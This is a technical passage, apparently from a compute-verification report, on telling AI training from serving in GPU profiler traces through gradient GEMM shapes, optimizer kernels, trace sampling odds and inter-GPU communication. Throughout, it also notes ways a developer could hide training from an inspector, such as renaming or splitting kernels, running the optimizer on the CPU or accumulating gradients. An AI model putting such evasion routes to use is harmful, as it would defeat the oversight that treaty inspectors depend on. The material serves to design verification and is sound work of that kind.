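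An inspector can identify weight-gradient GEMMs without knowing the model's dimensions beforehand. The token count recurs across the GEMMs of a pass, and each forward GEMM has one input with the shape of a weight matrix. If another GEMM sums over the token dimension and its output has that same shape, it is almost certainly computing a weight gradient. A transposed output, such as 12,288 × 4,096, also counts, because frameworks arrange the matrices differently.

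Both conditions matter, because some inference operations also sum over tokens. When attention runs as ordinary matrix multiplications, one of them sums over the tokens of the context, but its output still has a row for each token being processed. Linear attention, which condenses earlier text into a fixed-size matrix for each attention head, can sum over tokens and produce an output without a token dimension. These matrices are normally much smaller than the model's weight matrices.

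The test can also miss a weight gradient when the token count equals one of the model's dimensions. If NVIDIA's example used 4,096 tokens, the dW multiplication in the table would take a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a 4,096 × 12,288 matrix, just as the forward multiplication would. This could easily happen, since 4,096 is a natural choice for both sequence length and model width. The shrinking layer would still reveal the backward pass, because its dW output has 16,384 rows and every forward output would have 4,096. An inspector should therefore check all the layers in a block before ruling out weight gradients.

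When a profile lacks shapes, operator counts are a weaker substitute. In the forum profile, `aten::addmm` ran 168 times per step and `aten::mm` ran 359 times. PyTorch uses `addmm` for the forward pass of a layer with a bias and two `mm` calls for its gradients, so 168 such layers would account for 336 of the `mm` calls. Layers without biases could explain the other 23. This explanation also fits the profiler's estimate that `mm` performed 2.09 times as many arithmetic operations as `addmm`.

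The weight-gradient GEMM has good coverage, since even a tool that took only fifty samples would almost certainly catch one. It takes about a third of GEMM time in NVIDIA's example. In the Llama training trace that Jassani and colleagues published, it would account for about five of every 19 GEMMs in a layer, or roughly 21% of kernel time if the GEMMs took equally long.

Training a weight matrix by gradient descent is also hard without the weight-gradient multiplication. A developer could rename the kernel, or split the multiplication into pieces so that no single output was the size of the weight matrix. The pieces would still have to sum over tokens and together fill a matrix of that size, but an inspector would need to reassemble them to see this.

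### What layout letters add

If graph replay has removed the shapes, the kernel name may still contain a clue. Many NVIDIA GEMM names include a pair of letters such as `tn`, `nn` or `nt`, one for each input. `t` means the kernel reads that input transposed, and `n` means it reads it untransposed.

For a linear layer in PyTorch, the usual pairs are `tn` for the forward multiplication, `nn` for dX and `nt` for dW. They depend on how the code stores the matrices. If a developer stores W transposed, the forward and dX pairs swap, but dW remains `nt` because neither of its inputs is W. AMD's kernel names contain the same information in a different notation. In its linear-layer example, the forward kernel's name begins with `Cijk_Alik_Bljk_`, which corresponds to `tn`, while `Cijk_Ailk_Bjlk_` corresponds to `nt`.

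A trace in which `nt` kernels take about a third of GEMM time therefore looks more like training than serving. But the letters don't give dimension sizes, so they don't show whether a kernel summed over tokens or whether its output had the shape of a weight matrix. An inference program could also produce `nt` kernels by storing its activations in an unusual order.

A lack of `nt` kernels is even weaker evidence. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100, 8-bit floating-point GEMMs support only the `tn` arrangement. Training software therefore has to transpose some of the data beforehand, and all three multiplications can then have `tn` in their names. The extra transpose kernels might be a better clue than the letters in the GEMM names.

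### Operations specific to four-bit training

Four-bit formats make training faster but introduce rounding problems that developers handle with extra operations. NVIDIA's NVFP4 can represent only a few magnitudes before scaling: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Rounding to the nearest value would turn every 0.2 into 0, a consistent error that would erase many small gradients. NVIDIA instead uses stochastic rounding for gradients, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average. It would turn 0.2 into 0.5 with 40% probability and into 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2.

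Very large values cause a different problem, because they force the scale up and leave little precision for their neighbours. NVIDIA's software applies a random Hadamard transform to both inputs of the weight-gradient GEMM. The transform multiplies groups of 16 numbers by a 16 × 16 matrix H whose entries all have the same size but differ in sign, which spreads a large value over its group. It doesn't change the exact answer, because H is orthogonal, meaning that HᵀH is the identity matrix. When the software applies H along the token dimension,

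(HX)ᵀ(H·dY) = XᵀHᵀH·dY = Xᵀ·dY

These operations run outside the GEMM kernels, so they can appear as separate entries in a trace. They also take longer for some multiplications than for others. In NVFP4, the four dW multiplications in a block take 1.205 milliseconds when the benchmark converts the inputs in advance and 2.331 milliseconds when the conversion time is included. The forward multiplications increase less, from 1.254 to 1.932 milliseconds, as one would expect if only dW needs the Hadamard transforms.

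Stochastic rounding of gradients is strong evidence of a backward pass, since ordinary serving has no gradients to round. A Hadamard transform is less specific because some model compression methods use it during inference. An inspector who found one would want to check whether its output went into a GEMM that summed over tokens. Training in most number formats needs neither operation, and NVIDIA warns that its software can silently fall back from four-bit to 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

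### Recomputation repeats forward kernels

Computing dW requires X, the layer's input from the forward pass. To save memory, training code can discard X and recompute it before computing dW, a technique called activation recomputation or activation checkpointing.

*train_gpt2.cu* recomputes only operations that take little time. By default, it recomputes the activation function (GELU) but keeps the results of layer normalization, and a higher setting recomputes both. Recomputing GELU lets all the layers share one buffer for its output, so the 12-layer version of GPT-2 needs one such buffer instead of twelve, but a small kernel has to run again for each layer.

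Larger runs often rerun the forward pass through nearly whole layers, including their GEMMs, as in the Llama trace. If a full forward pass takes one unit of GEMM work, the backward pass takes two, so repeating the forward pass raises the total from three units to four and lowers dW's share from a third to a quarter. A short sample from a GPU that is only training could also contain more forward than backward kernels.

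Forward kernels in the middle of backward work could come from recomputation or from a server sharing the GPU. Recomputation has a more regular pattern. The repeated kernels for a layer run just before that layer's gradients and process the same number of tokens as the original forward pass. They also don't need to write to a KV cache. In PyTorch, the forward operators can appear inside an autograd engine event. In one version of this, called a reentrant backward, a node starts a second backward pass while the first is still running.

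Some recomputation happens inside a backward kernel, so it doesn't appear separately in the list of kernels. FlashAttention's forward kernel saves only a summary of each token's attention scores, and its backward kernel uses that summary to recompute the attention probabilities.

### Gradients without an update

Gradients also have uses that don't change a model. To find which words in a prompt most affected an answer, a developer can compute the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the input vectors. Words with larger gradients had more local influence on the score. Some attribution methods repeat this calculation for many modified versions of the input, so they can produce long stretches of backward work.

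A trace of a workload that computes gradients only with respect to its input would contain autograd engine events, names ending in `Backward0`, and backward attention kernels. An inspector who searched only for those would classify the workload as training. The GEMM shapes should distinguish it from training, because propagating the gradient back to the input requires each layer's input gradient (dX) but not its weight gradient (dW).

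PyTorch can take advantage of this. Its `autograd.grad()` returns gradients only for the inputs the developer names, and the engine prunes paths that don't lead to them. A check in the source code, `task_should_compute_output`, lets a node skip a gradient nobody requested. In NVIDIA's example, attribution would run the forward multiplications (4.196 milliseconds per block) and the dX multiplications (4.290 milliseconds) but skip the dW multiplications (4.272 milliseconds). The backward pass would then need about as much GEMM time as the forward pass, instead of twice as much.

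How the developer requests the gradients makes a large difference:

| Workload | Backward attention | dX GEMMs | dW GEMMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution with `autograd.grad()` for the input only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attribution with `backward()` and frozen weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attribution with `backward()` and default settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

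Freezing a weight in PyTorch means marking it as not needing a gradient. Parameters are not frozen by default, so a developer who calls `backward()` gets a gradient for every weight, even if they only want the input's gradient. Compiled code may also compute unwanted weight gradients, because the compiler sets which gradients the backward pass computes before the developer requests any. Some research needs weight gradients but doesn't update the weights, for example to estimate which training documents most influenced a model's answer.

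The shape test can also miss training when most weights are frozen. Low-rank fine-tuning produces weight gradients only for small added matrices. A developer can also freeze the whole model and train only a soft prompt, which is a short sequence of input vectors. The GEMMs would then be the same as in attribution, even though gradient descent is optimizing the prompt.

A weight-gradient GEMM shows that a GPU computed how to change the weights, but doesn't show that it changed them. With default settings, the only remaining difference between attribution and single-GPU training would be that attribution has no optimizer step. A short sample of real training can also lack that step if the training uses gradient accumulation.

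## Optimizer kernels

An optimizer kernel updates weights from gradients, which serving does not require, so it is even more specific to training than the weight-gradient GEMM. It is also easier to miss, because it runs once per training step and can take less than 1% of the GPU's time.

### The Adam update

Adam and its close variant AdamW are the standard optimizers for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adam* gives the update, in which θ is a weight, g is its gradient and t is the number of the current step:

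```
m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θ ← θ − γ · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

m is the running average of the gradient, and v is the running average of its square. The constants β₁ and β₂, by default 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly the averages change. Both averages start at zero, which makes their early values too small, so m̂ and v̂ are corrected versions. The learning rate γ (0.001 by default) sets the size of the update, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

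If a weight's first gradient is 0.2, then m is 0.02 and v is 0.00004. The corrections turn these into 0.2 and 0.04. The ratio 0.2 / √0.04 is 1, so the weight falls by 0.001. A first gradient of 0.002 would produce almost exactly the same change, because the division cancels the gradient's scale.

AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. PyTorch now runs AdamW through Adam's function, so the two look much alike in a trace.

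Each weight's update depends only on its own θ, g, m and v, so the arithmetic is elementwise. The arrays have the same shapes as the model's weights, with no token dimension, whereas elementwise kernels in a forward pass mostly work on activations, whose size depends on the number of tokens. If a trace includes shapes, an inspector can look for elementwise operators that repeatedly modify weight-shaped arrays. A server may also modify such arrays when it loads a model or merges a fine-tuned adapter into it, but it wouldn't do so every few seconds.

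### One update, three implementations

PyTorch has three main kinds of optimizer implementation: for-loop, foreach and fused. The for-loop version updates one weight tensor at a time. Without weight decay, Adam needs seven GPU operations per tensor. `lerp_` updates m, `mul_` and `addcmul_` update v, `sqrt`, `div` and `add_` compute the denominator, and `addcdiv_` changes the weights. Llama 3 8B has 291 weight tensors (nine in each of its 32 layers and three others). One update would therefore launch about 2,000 small kernels, with the same names as kernels for ordinary elementwise arithmetic.

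Updates of this kind used to take a large part of a training step. *Daydream* (Zhu, Phanishayee and Pekhimenko, 2020) reports 2,633 elementwise kernels in the weight update of BERT-base, an early language model, and 5,164 for BERT-large. The number of launches grows with the number of weight tensors, and BERT-large has twice as many layers. The updates took around 30% and 45% of a step respectively, mainly because the CPU could not launch so many short kernels quickly enough. NVIDIA's FusedAdam merges them into one kernel. Zhu and colleagues predicted that this would improve BERT-large's step time by 38.7%, with an error under 7%.

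The foreach version keeps the seven operations but applies each to a whole list of tensors. Its operators have names such as `aten::_foreach_addcdiv_`, and their kernel names contain `multi_tensor_apply_kernel`. PyTorch's tests check a profile for that string (*check if `multi_tensor_apply_kernel` was called*).

The forum profile in *Speeding up backward pass* shows how much the foreach version reduces kernel launches. The model had 583 weight tensors that received gradients, so a for-loop would have launched about 4,000 kernels per step. With the foreach version, `_foreach_lerp_`, `_foreach_addcmul_` and `_foreach_addcdiv_` each ran twice per step. They probably ran twice because the developer had split the weights into two groups, as a Kempner Institute training framework does to apply weight decay to weight matrices but not to biases or normalization weights.

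TraceLens's `multi_tensor_apply` category also includes plain copies, so the operator name matters. `_foreach_addcdiv_` is much better evidence of training than `_foreach_copy_` because it divides one list of tensors by another and adds the result to a third, as the last step of the Adam algorithm requires.

The fused version does all the arithmetic in one pass. Its inputs, listed in PyTorch's *Function at::_fused_adamw*, include the weights, the gradients and both running averages. The GPU kernel's full name contains `FusedAdamMathFunctor`, so an inspector could recognize the kernel even after graph replay had removed the operators.

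| Implementation | Typical operators | GPU launches for one Llama 3 8B update |
|---|---|---|
| For-loop | `aten::lerp_`, `aten::addcmul_`, `aten::addcdiv_` | About 2,000 |
| Foreach | `aten::_foreach_lerp_`, `aten::_foreach_addcmul_`, `aten::_foreach_addcdiv_` | One or more for each of seven operators |
| Fused | `aten::_fused_adam_`, `aten::_fused_adamw_` | One or more for a single operator |

PyTorch uses the foreach version by default on NVIDIA GPUs. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.optimizer* explains that the developers wanted the newer fused version to be tested through use before making it the default. Users can choose the fused version, and the Kempner Institute's framework enables it in its standard configurations.

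Training does not require kernels with any of these names. *train_gpt2.cu*, for example, uses its own `adamw_kernel3`. A developer can also compile the optimizer. In an example from the forum post *Performance Comparison between Torch.Compile and APEX optimizers*, PyTorch's compiler replaces the usual operators with generated Triton kernels.

Some researchers replace Adam's formula with a small neural network that computes the update. According to *PyLO* (2026), a simple implementation of such a learned optimizer launches 74 to 252 kernels per weight tensor, while a fused one makes two passes. A search for Adam's operators would probably miss both implementations.

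### The step label and the operations around it

PyTorch labels the optimizer step, and the label is easier to find than any kernel. The optimizer base class wraps each optimizer's `step` function in a profiler annotation that includes the optimizer's class name, such as `Optimizer.step#AdamW.step`. Custom optimizers built on the base class get their own label automatically.

A profiler label for an optimizer's `step()` call is strong evidence that a program called the optimizer, but not that any weight changed. PyTorch's Adam skips weights that have no gradient, so the call could produce a label without updating anything. An inspector should check that the call launched GPU kernels, though these would still leave the weights unchanged if the learning rate were zero. A missing label doesn't rule out training, because a developer can write the update outside PyTorch's optimizer class, and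 a profile restricted to GPU activity omits the label.

Training code often clips the gradients just before the update to limit how much one unusual batch can change the model. It computes their overall norm, √(Σg²), and scales all the gradients down if the norm exceeds a limit. The forum profile contains one `aten::_foreach_norm` call per step, which fits this calculation, and *train_gpt2.cu* has a function named `global_norm_squared`. Because the sum includes every gradient, the GPU can't finish it until the backward pass is over. A norm over weight-shaped arrays, followed by elementwise updates to arrays of the same shapes, is a good sign of an optimizer step even when the names are unfamiliar.

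Training in the 16-bit format FP16 adds another check, for gradient overflow. FP16 rounds very small gradients to zero, so developers multiply the loss by a large factor, which enlarges every gradient, and undo the scaling before the update. If the factor is too large, some gradients overflow to infinity and the software has to skip the update. PyTorch's fused Adam accepts the scale and an overflow flag as inputs, so it can unscale the gradients and skip the update inside its kernel. The other two versions don't accept these inputs and leave the work to separate operators. Training in BF16 rarely needs any of this, because BF16 covers about the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

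Because of the overflow check, an optimizer kernel can run without updating anything. The multi-tensor Adam kernel in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library, for example, exits immediately if a flag is set. In a trace, only the kernel's unusually short duration would indicate that it skipped the update.

Clearing the old gradients leaves less evidence. According to PyTorch's *Muon* documentation, `zero_grad` discards the gradients by default instead of filling them with zeros. It used no GPU time in the forum profile. *train_gpt2.cu* fills them with zeros using `cudaMemset`, which a profiler records as a memory operation instead of a kernel.

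### Memory traffic and time

Adam does little arithmetic on a large amount of data. If all values are in 32-bit format, the fused version reads four numbers per weight (θ, g, m and v), or 16 bytes, and writes back three (θ, m and v), or 12 bytes. Llama 3 8B has 8.03 billion weights, so one update moves

8.03 billion × 28 bytes ≈ 225 GB

Just storing those four numbers for every weight takes about 128 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100, so large runs divide them among GPUs. With eight GPUs, each moves about 28 GB, which takes at least 8 milliseconds at an H100's peak memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. If every GPU instead holds a full copy, each one does the whole update.

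Lower precision doesn't always reduce memory traffic. *train_gpt2.cu* keeps both running averages in 32 bits and, by default, a 32-bit master copy of the weights beside the 16-bit copy that the model uses. An update with 16-bit gradients reads 14 bytes per weight and writes 14, for a total of 28, the same as an update done entirely in 32 bits.

The foreach version moves more data because each operation reads its inputs from memory and writes its result back. Together, the seven operations move about 72 bytes per weight, 2.6 times as much as the fused version. For Llama 3 8B, that is about 580 GB per update.

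Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved. Adam performs roughly 13 operations per weight, and the fused version moves 28 bytes per weight, so its intensity is about 0.5. The forward multiplication in NVIDIA's example from the previous section has an intensity of about 2,600. During an update, the GPU's arithmetic units mostly wait for memory, which can also change how much power the chip draws. Decode is often limited by memory too, but it mainly reads weights and cached keys and values. Adam writes almost as much as it reads, so hardware counters that separate reads from writes could help distinguish the two.

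The update takes the same time however many tokens the model has just processed. If it takes O seconds, and the forward and backward passes take c seconds per token for T tokens, its share of a step is

share = O / (O + cT)

The share falls as T rises. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2023) measured both ends of this range while training Llama2-7B on 350-token sequences with eight A800s, a version of NVIDIA's A100 for the Chinese market.

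| Sequences per GPU | Forward and backward passes | Optimizer | Optimizer's share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 ms | 193.9 ms | 36.9% |
| 32, with recomputation | 3,553 ms | 187.7 ms | 5.1% |

The 36.9% figure comes from a tiny batch of 700 tokens per GPU. If the same GPUs had accumulated gradients over ten of the larger batches before each update, the optimizer's share would have been about 0.5%.

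Newer traces are closer to that lower figure. In the forum profile, the AdamW step took 5.0 of 547 milliseconds of GPU time (0.9%), although the model probably had fewer than four million weights. The 2026 Llama trace from Jassani and colleagues is more relevant to large runs. If the four `multi_tensor_apply` calls that weren't copies were the weight updates, the optimizer took 0.13% of kernel time, or about 37 milliseconds of each 28-second step.

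### Muon adds matrix multiplications

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of as a collection of separate numbers. It keeps one running total of past gradients, B, for each matrix. PyTorch gives the default update as

```
B ← μ·B + g
O = NS(g + μ·B)
θ ← θ − γ·λ·θ − γ′·O
```

The constant μ, 0.95 by default, controls how quickly old gradients fade. The term with λ is weight decay, and γ′ is the learning rate adjusted for the shape of the matrix. NS is the Newton–Schulz iteration, which approximately replaces a matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. This makes the update change the weights by a similar amount in every direction, so a few strong directions don't dominate.

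Newton–Schulz starts with the input matrix, scaled to a standard size, as X. It then repeats two lines, by default five times:

```
A = X·Xᵀ
X ← a·X + (b·A + c·A·A)·X
```

The default constants a, b and c are 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315. The rounds bring the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) close to 1, but not exactly to 1, so the result is only roughly orthogonal. For example, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71 over five rounds.

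Each round needs three matrix multiplications: X·Xᵀ, A·A, and the product of the bracket with X. The last two appear explicitly in the code by Jordan (2024), who developed the method. Five rounds make 15 multiplications per weight matrix. Llama 3 8B has 224 matrices in its layers, so a straightforward Muon update would run 3,360 GEMMs, compared with about 675 in one forward and backward pass. An inspector who used the ratio of `aten::mm` to `aten::addmm` calls to identify training could get a very misleading answer.

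Shapes distinguish these multiplications from the rest of training. In NVIDIA's example, the layer with a 4,096 × 12,288 weight matrix would produce the following GEMMs:

| Multiplication | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X·Xᵀ | 4,096 × 12,288 and 12,288 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| A·A | 4,096 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| (b·A + c·A·A)·X | 4,096 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 12,288 | 4,096 × 12,288 |

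The number of tokens, 15,872, doesn't appear in any of them. The last output has the same shape as the weights, so an inspector who checked only output shapes would mistake it for a weight gradient. On its own, it could also be mistaken for the forward multiplication of a 4,096-token batch. The repeating group of three is much harder to confuse with anything else, and ordinary serving doesn't need it.

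The extra arithmetic matters mainly for small batches. For this matrix, Newton–Schulz takes about 4.8 trillion operations, almost exactly as many as the layer's forward and backward multiplications for 15,872 tokens. With four million tokens per step, it would add about 0.4% to the layer's arithmetic.

Muon's kernels don't always have GEMM names. X·Xᵀ is symmetric, so a program needs to compute only half of it. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.muon* has Triton kernels that do this. NVIDIA's *Source code for emerging_optimizers.orthogonalized_optimizers.muon* has a similar option, `use_syrk`, named after the traditional term for this operation in linear algebra libraries.

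PyTorch's Muon optimizer accepts only two-dimensional weights, and PyTorch recommends AdamW for embeddings, biases and other parameters. A trace of a typical Muon run would therefore contain both `Optimizer.step#Muon.step` and `Optimizer.step#AdamW.step`.

A list of optimizer signatures that covered only Adam would be out of date, because developers already use Muon in very large runs. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, above the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. According to NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.muon*, the company's Megatron-Core library for training models across many GPUs also supports Muon for matrices split between GPUs.

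### How long a trace has to be

Even a distinctive kernel is useful only if the trace includes it. Suppose an optimizer step lasts d seconds and recurs every P seconds, and an inspector records for w seconds from a random moment. The recording catches at least part of the step if it begins during the step or less than w seconds before it. Those starting times add up to w + d seconds in every P, so

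P(caught) = min(1, (w + d) / P)

If training runs a step every 20 seconds and each optimizer update takes 0.1 seconds, an inspector who records a 5-second trace at a random time has a 5.1 / 20, or about 26%, chance of capturing any part of an update.

Failing to find an optimizer in such a trace is therefore only weak evidence against training. Of training traces, 74.5% would lack one, as would practically all serving traces, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.75. If one in ten GPUs at a site is training, this result would lower the probability that the inspected GPU is training only from 10% to about 7.6%.

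Gradient accumulation lengthens P, the interval between optimizer updates. With Zhang and colleagues' larger batch, a full step took about 3.7 seconds, so a 5-second trace would always include some optimizer kernels. Accumulating gradients over ten such batches would lengthen the interval to about 36 seconds and reduce the probability of recording any optimizer kernels to about 15%. For the Llama trace from Jassani and colleagues, with 28-second steps that include perhaps 37 milliseconds of optimizer updates, the probability would be about 18%.

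One long recording is more likely to catch an optimizer update than several short ones. In the example with an update every 20 seconds, ten separate 5-second traces at random times would have about a 95% chance of catching one, while a single 20-second trace would be certain to. Fifty samples of single random moments would have only about a 22% chance of landing on a 0.1-second update. An inspector who doesn't know the interval could keep recording until the pattern of forward and backward passes has repeated many times. A developer could still accumulate gradients for longer than the inspector expects, but very large batches eventually waste computing power, which limits how long a developer would want to do this.

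A longer trace won't reveal optimizer kernels if the GPU doesn't run the optimizer. To save GPU memory, some training software keeps the running averages in the host computer's memory and lets the CPU do the update. The GPU trace would then contain transfers of gradients to the host and of new weights back, but no optimizer kernels. Zhang and colleagues found that moving the optimizer data to the host cut Llama2-7B's training speed from 22,609 tokens per second to 12,322, with recomputation and 64 sequences per GPU. A developer could therefore hide the optimizer this way and still train at a little over half the normal speed, although the host's part of the trace might still contain the step label.

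## Gradient reduction and other communication between GPUs

A developer can move the optimizer off the GPU, but a large training run still has to combine the gradients that its GPUs compute from different text. Inference servers also have to pass data between GPUs, often with the same operations. To tell training from serving, an inspector needs to know which tensor the GPUs are sending, how big it is and when they send it.

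### Four collectives

Suppose GPU A holds the numbers 1 and 2, and GPU B holds 3 and 4. The table shows what each GPU holds after each main collective. The all-gather row starts from the result of the reduce-scatter (A holds 4, B holds 6), because an all-gather assembles pieces that the GPUs already hold.

| Collective | A ends with | B ends with | Data each of n GPUs sends, for a tensor of size S |
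|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 2(n − 1)/n × S |
| Reduce-scatter | 4 | 6 | (n − 1)/n × S |
| All-gather | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | (n − 1)/n × S |
| All-to-all | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | (n − 1)/n × S |

The first three formulas come from AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* and assume that the GPUs form a ring, in which each one sends only to its neighbour. With eight GPUs, an all-reduce cuts the tensor into eight chunks. The GPUs take seven steps to add up the chunks and seven more to pass the sums around. Each GPU sends one chunk per step, or 14/8 × S in total. The first seven steps are a reduce-scatter and the last seven are an all-gather. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* confirms that running these two collectives in sequence is equivalent to an all-reduce. GPUs can also exchange data in pairs, with one calling send and the other receive.

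### When training reduces gradients

In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model. The forward pass needs no communication, but the GPUs all-reduce every gradient before the optimizer step so that all copies apply the same gradients and stay identical. PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) describes how the framework groups gradients into buckets and attaches a hook to each weight tensor. When the last gradient in a bucket is ready, the hook starts an all-reduce, which runs while the backward pass continues through earlier layers.

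The default bucket size is 25 MB, according to a copy of PyTorch's documentation in Caffe2's *Python API*. Buckets hold whole gradients, so some are much larger. Llama 3 8B has weight matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, and the gradient of each takes 117 MB in a 16-bit format.

In fully sharded training (FSDP), the GPUs have to assemble each layer's weights from their separate slices before they can use them. PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024) gives this order for a typical layer:

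```
forward:   all-gather weights → compute → discard full weights
backward:  all-gather weights → compute gradients → reduce-scatter gradients
```

After the reduce-scatter, each GPU has the summed gradients for its own slice of the weights, which is all its optimizer needs. Developers usually make each layer one communication group and put the remaining weights, such as the embeddings, in a final group. The Llama trace from Jassani and colleagues has 162 reduce-scatters because it covers two steps, each with 80 layers and one final group. PyTorch uses the name `chunk_cat` for the copy that fills the reduce-scatter's buffer, which confirms that `aten::_chunk_cat` was packing gradients in that trace.

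The weight all-gathers are weaker evidence of training. Evaluating a sharded model also requires assembling the weights for each layer, but there are no gradients to reduce.

With gradient accumulation, PyTorch lets developers skip the reduction until the last backward pass before an update. A trace is still more likely to catch the reduction than the optimizer, because the reduction extends over most of that pass. In the earlier example with ten large batches per update, the last backward pass would take about 2.7 of the 36 seconds, so a 5-second trace would have about a 21% chance of catching some of the reduction, compared with 15% for the optimizer.

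### What serving sends

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across several GPUs, and is often used when a model is too large or too slow on one. Each GPU computes a partial sum of the layer's output, and an all-reduce adds the parts. Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, profiled Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM with a single request of 128 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens. Each pass ran 65 all-reduces, two for each of the 32 layers and one for the embedding. In the single prefill pass, they operated on tensors of 128 × 4,096 numbers. The 127 decode passes ran 8,255 in total, on tensors of 1 × 4,096. The counts and shapes were the same with two GPUs and with four.

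Both training and serving can use pipeline parallelism, which puts consecutive groups of layers on different GPUs and sends each group's output to the next. Training also sends gradients back through the groups. In serving, as Xu and colleagues note, the GPU with the first layers receives no gradients from the others. If that GPU regularly receives tensors as large as the ones it sends, it is probably taking part in a backward pass.

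Mixture-of-experts models use all-to-all exchanges to send each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and then to return the results. Training repeats these exchanges with gradients in the backward pass. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, traced training of xAI's Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model, on up to 4,096 GPUs and found all-to-all in addition to the usual collectives. The presence of all-to-all is therefore better evidence of a mixture-of-experts model than of training or serving.

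Some serving systems run prefill and decode on separate machines, so the prefill machine must send its cached keys and values to the decode machine. Llama 3 8B caches about 131 kB per token in a 16-bit format, or 1.07 GB for a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Ordinary pretraining has no equivalent transfer. The transfer may not appear as a kernel in the trace, though, because many network cards can read GPU memory directly.

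| Operation | What training sends | What serving sends |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | Gradients; partial sums from split layers | Partial sums from split layers |
| Reduce-scatter | Gradients; activations in some split layers | Activations in some split layers |
| All-gather | Weights; activations | Activations |
| All-to-all | Tokens for experts, and their gradients | Tokens for experts |
| Send and receive | Activations forwards, gradients backwards | Activations forwards; cached keys and values |

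No name in the first column identifies training on its own. Reduce-scatter comes closest, but some software replaces the all-reduce for a split layer with a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. The library's name doesn't identify training either. Meta developed NCCLX for Llama 4, and *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes it as handling all communication for both training and inference.

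### Testing the messages

In plain data-parallel training of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, the gradients for the model's 8.03 billion weights take about 16 GB in a 16-bit format. With a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends 14/8 of that amount, or about 28 GB, per step.

Suppose eight GPUs serve the same model with every layer split among them. When they decode 64 sequences at once, each all-reduce covers 64 × 4,096 numbers, or about 0.5 MB, far below PyTorch's 25 MB bucket. But a prefill of 8,192 tokens produces messages of 67 MB. An inspector who treated every large all-reduce as a gradient reduction would mistake servers that handle long prompts for training systems.

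The total number of bytes sent doesn't reliably distinguish training from serving. The prefill needs 65 of those all-reduces, so each GPU sends about 7.6 GB, and four such prefills send more data than the gradient reduction for a whole training step. A busy server could easily send more data per second than a training run.

A better test is whether the message sizes in one step add up to the number of weights in the model. With FSDP and one group per layer, each step of Llama 3 8B training has 32 reduce-scatters of 218,112,000 numbers and one of about 1.05 billion, for a total of 8.03 billion, which matches the number of weights. The same set of messages recurs at every step. In serving, message sizes depend on how many tokens are in the batch, and their total would match the number of weights only by coincidence.

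Bonato and colleagues found that each GPU took part in 202 collectives during a training iteration of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 GPUs. These had only 15 distinct combinations of type, size and routing. Twelve had sizes set by the weight tensors, and three were reductions of single numbers. Repetition alone doesn't distinguish training from serving, since a server decoding a steady batch also repeats one message size thousands of times.

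GPUs reduce gradients only for the weights being trained. Low-rank fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B might train 42 million added weights, whose gradients total 84 MB, close to the size of a single message from the long prefill.

The number format of a reduction gives some evidence of whether a workload is training or serving. PyTorch and NVIDIA's Megatron-Core can both reduce gradients in 32 bits while the model computes in 16, which reduces rounding errors when summing over many GPUs. Inference servers rarely keep activations in 32 bits, so large 32-bit reductions suggest training. Sixteen-bit reductions give almost no evidence either way, because PyTorch normally reduces gradients in the model's compute format.

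Timing helps too. No earlier layer has to wait for a gradient reduction, but when GPUs share a layer, the next operation usually can't start until the all-reduce finishes. Kundu and colleagues model the time for a ring all-reduce as

T = 2K(N − 1) / (N × BW) + 2l(N − 1)

K is the message size, N the number of GPUs, BW the bandwidth and l the delay per step. With eight GPUs, 450 GB/s and a delay of one microsecond per step, the 0.5 MB decode message takes 2 microseconds to transfer, plus 14 microseconds of total delay. Sending all 16 GB of gradients at once takes 62 milliseconds to transfer, plus the same 14 microseconds of delay. Decode therefore tends to produce a rapid series of short collectives, with computation stopped during each one. Training with split layers also produces blocking all-reduces, so an inspector who finds them still has to look for gradient reductions among them.

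### Missing names and missing kernels

These tests need details that a trace may not contain. At best, the PyTorch profiler records each collective's type, number format, element count and participating GPUs, and AMD's TraceLens groups collectives by these fields. In the vLLM forum thread *Why the nccl communication type is miss in Pytorch profiler*, a user who had profiled Llama 3 decoding on AMD GPUs reported entries that gave only the name `ncclDevKernel_Generic`. Of the two examples the user posted, the one without a type is the CPU's launch call. The other is the kernel itself, and its details identify a broadcast (a copy from one GPU to the rest) of 4,001 integers among eight GPUs. An inspector should therefore check the kernel entries before deciding that the type is missing, although graph replay may remove it from those too.

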